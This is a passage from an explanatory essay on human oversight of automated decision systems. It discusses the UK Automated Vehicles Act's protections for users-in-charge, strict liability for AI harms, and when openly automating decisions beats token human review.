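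| She tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it should not | No |

To use this protection, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time had not run out. If she argues instead that the car failed to cope, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence will probably be in the company's records, though the Act allows rules requiring the company to share them.

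A user-in-charge who has stopped paying attention may still struggle to take over, and the Act sets no minimum time for doing so. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, the government has been asking what safeguards a demand to take over needs, including a minimum response time. But the car has to cope if nobody responds, so the user-in-charge should never be the last safeguard in the way Vasquez was.

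The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both cars needed someone to watch the road. It protects people who use an authorised car, regardless of how much they could have done to prevent a crash, but gives no new protection to someone overseeing an unauthorised one.

Nobody can claim the protection yet. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The law firm expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Restrictions on marketing driver-assistance features as self-driving will start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

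Permits for driverless passenger services have been available under another part of the Act since 15 May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September under the older rules for private hire cars. A licensed driver must therefore be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

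### Making companies pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody proves it was careless. If victims have to prove negligence, the company can point to a reviewer as evidence of care, even if she corrects nothing. Strict liability removes that defence, so the company gains from hiring her only if she prevents harm. The cautious reviewer who cost about $600 for each error she removed would be worth hiring only if an error cost the company more than that.

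Some laws already work partly like this. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) lists as in force, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they generally have to show that the product was defective. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help someone wrongly refused a loan.

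Strict liability can drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, and Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation scheme. An AI system could also become too expensive to offer even if it made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, particularly if those people's employers had to pay only for proven negligence. Small developers might be unable to buy insurance, and a company with few assets could go bankrupt before it paid its victims.

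It is also hard to decide which company should pay, because the maker can fix the software but the deployer sets the caseload. Making both liable to the victim and letting them divide the cost between themselves protects the victim but leads to more litigation. Even when strict liability makes the companies pay, an employer can still dismiss the overseer or call the accident human error.

### Removing the overseer

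If a reviewer's overrides do more harm than good, a company that is liable for errors has little reason to keep her. Openly automating the decision is better than token review if money can repair the harm, the system's owner can pay, and the people affected know that a machine decided and can ask for a person to review the decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender's software rejects 100,000 applicants, 2,000 of them wrongly. An employee who signs the rejections without reading them corrects almost nothing. If the lender instead admits that the decisions are automatic and offers a review, perhaps 10% of the wrongly rejected applicants and 1% of the others will ask for one. Reviewing those 1,180 files at ten minutes each would take about 197 hours. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the errors in them would correct 160. Because 1,840 errors would remain, the lender should also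 audit a random sample of the uncontested rejections.

Full automation is worse when nobody can make the owner answer for the harm. Money cannot bring back the children killed in Minab, and their families have little chance of making the US government pay. Removing the operator from a weapon would also remove someone who might refuse to fire. Liability gives owners little reason to prevent errors that people may never discover, such as software wrongly rejecting a job application before anyone sees it. An overseer who knows things the software does not, as Allegheny's call screeners did, is worth keeping even if she misses most errors.

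A company can dismiss its human reviewers long before the law makes it liable for the errors they would have caught. The Automated Vehicles Act deals with this by linking the removal of human control to responsibility. Once the relevant section is in force, it will be an offence to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless a licensed operator oversees the journey. The operator must take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The maximum sentence for the offence will be life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

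A person who could do little to prevent a crash might still be worth having on board, because a driver does more than watch for the software's mistakes. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency, and that older and disabled people would have nobody to help them into a driverless car.
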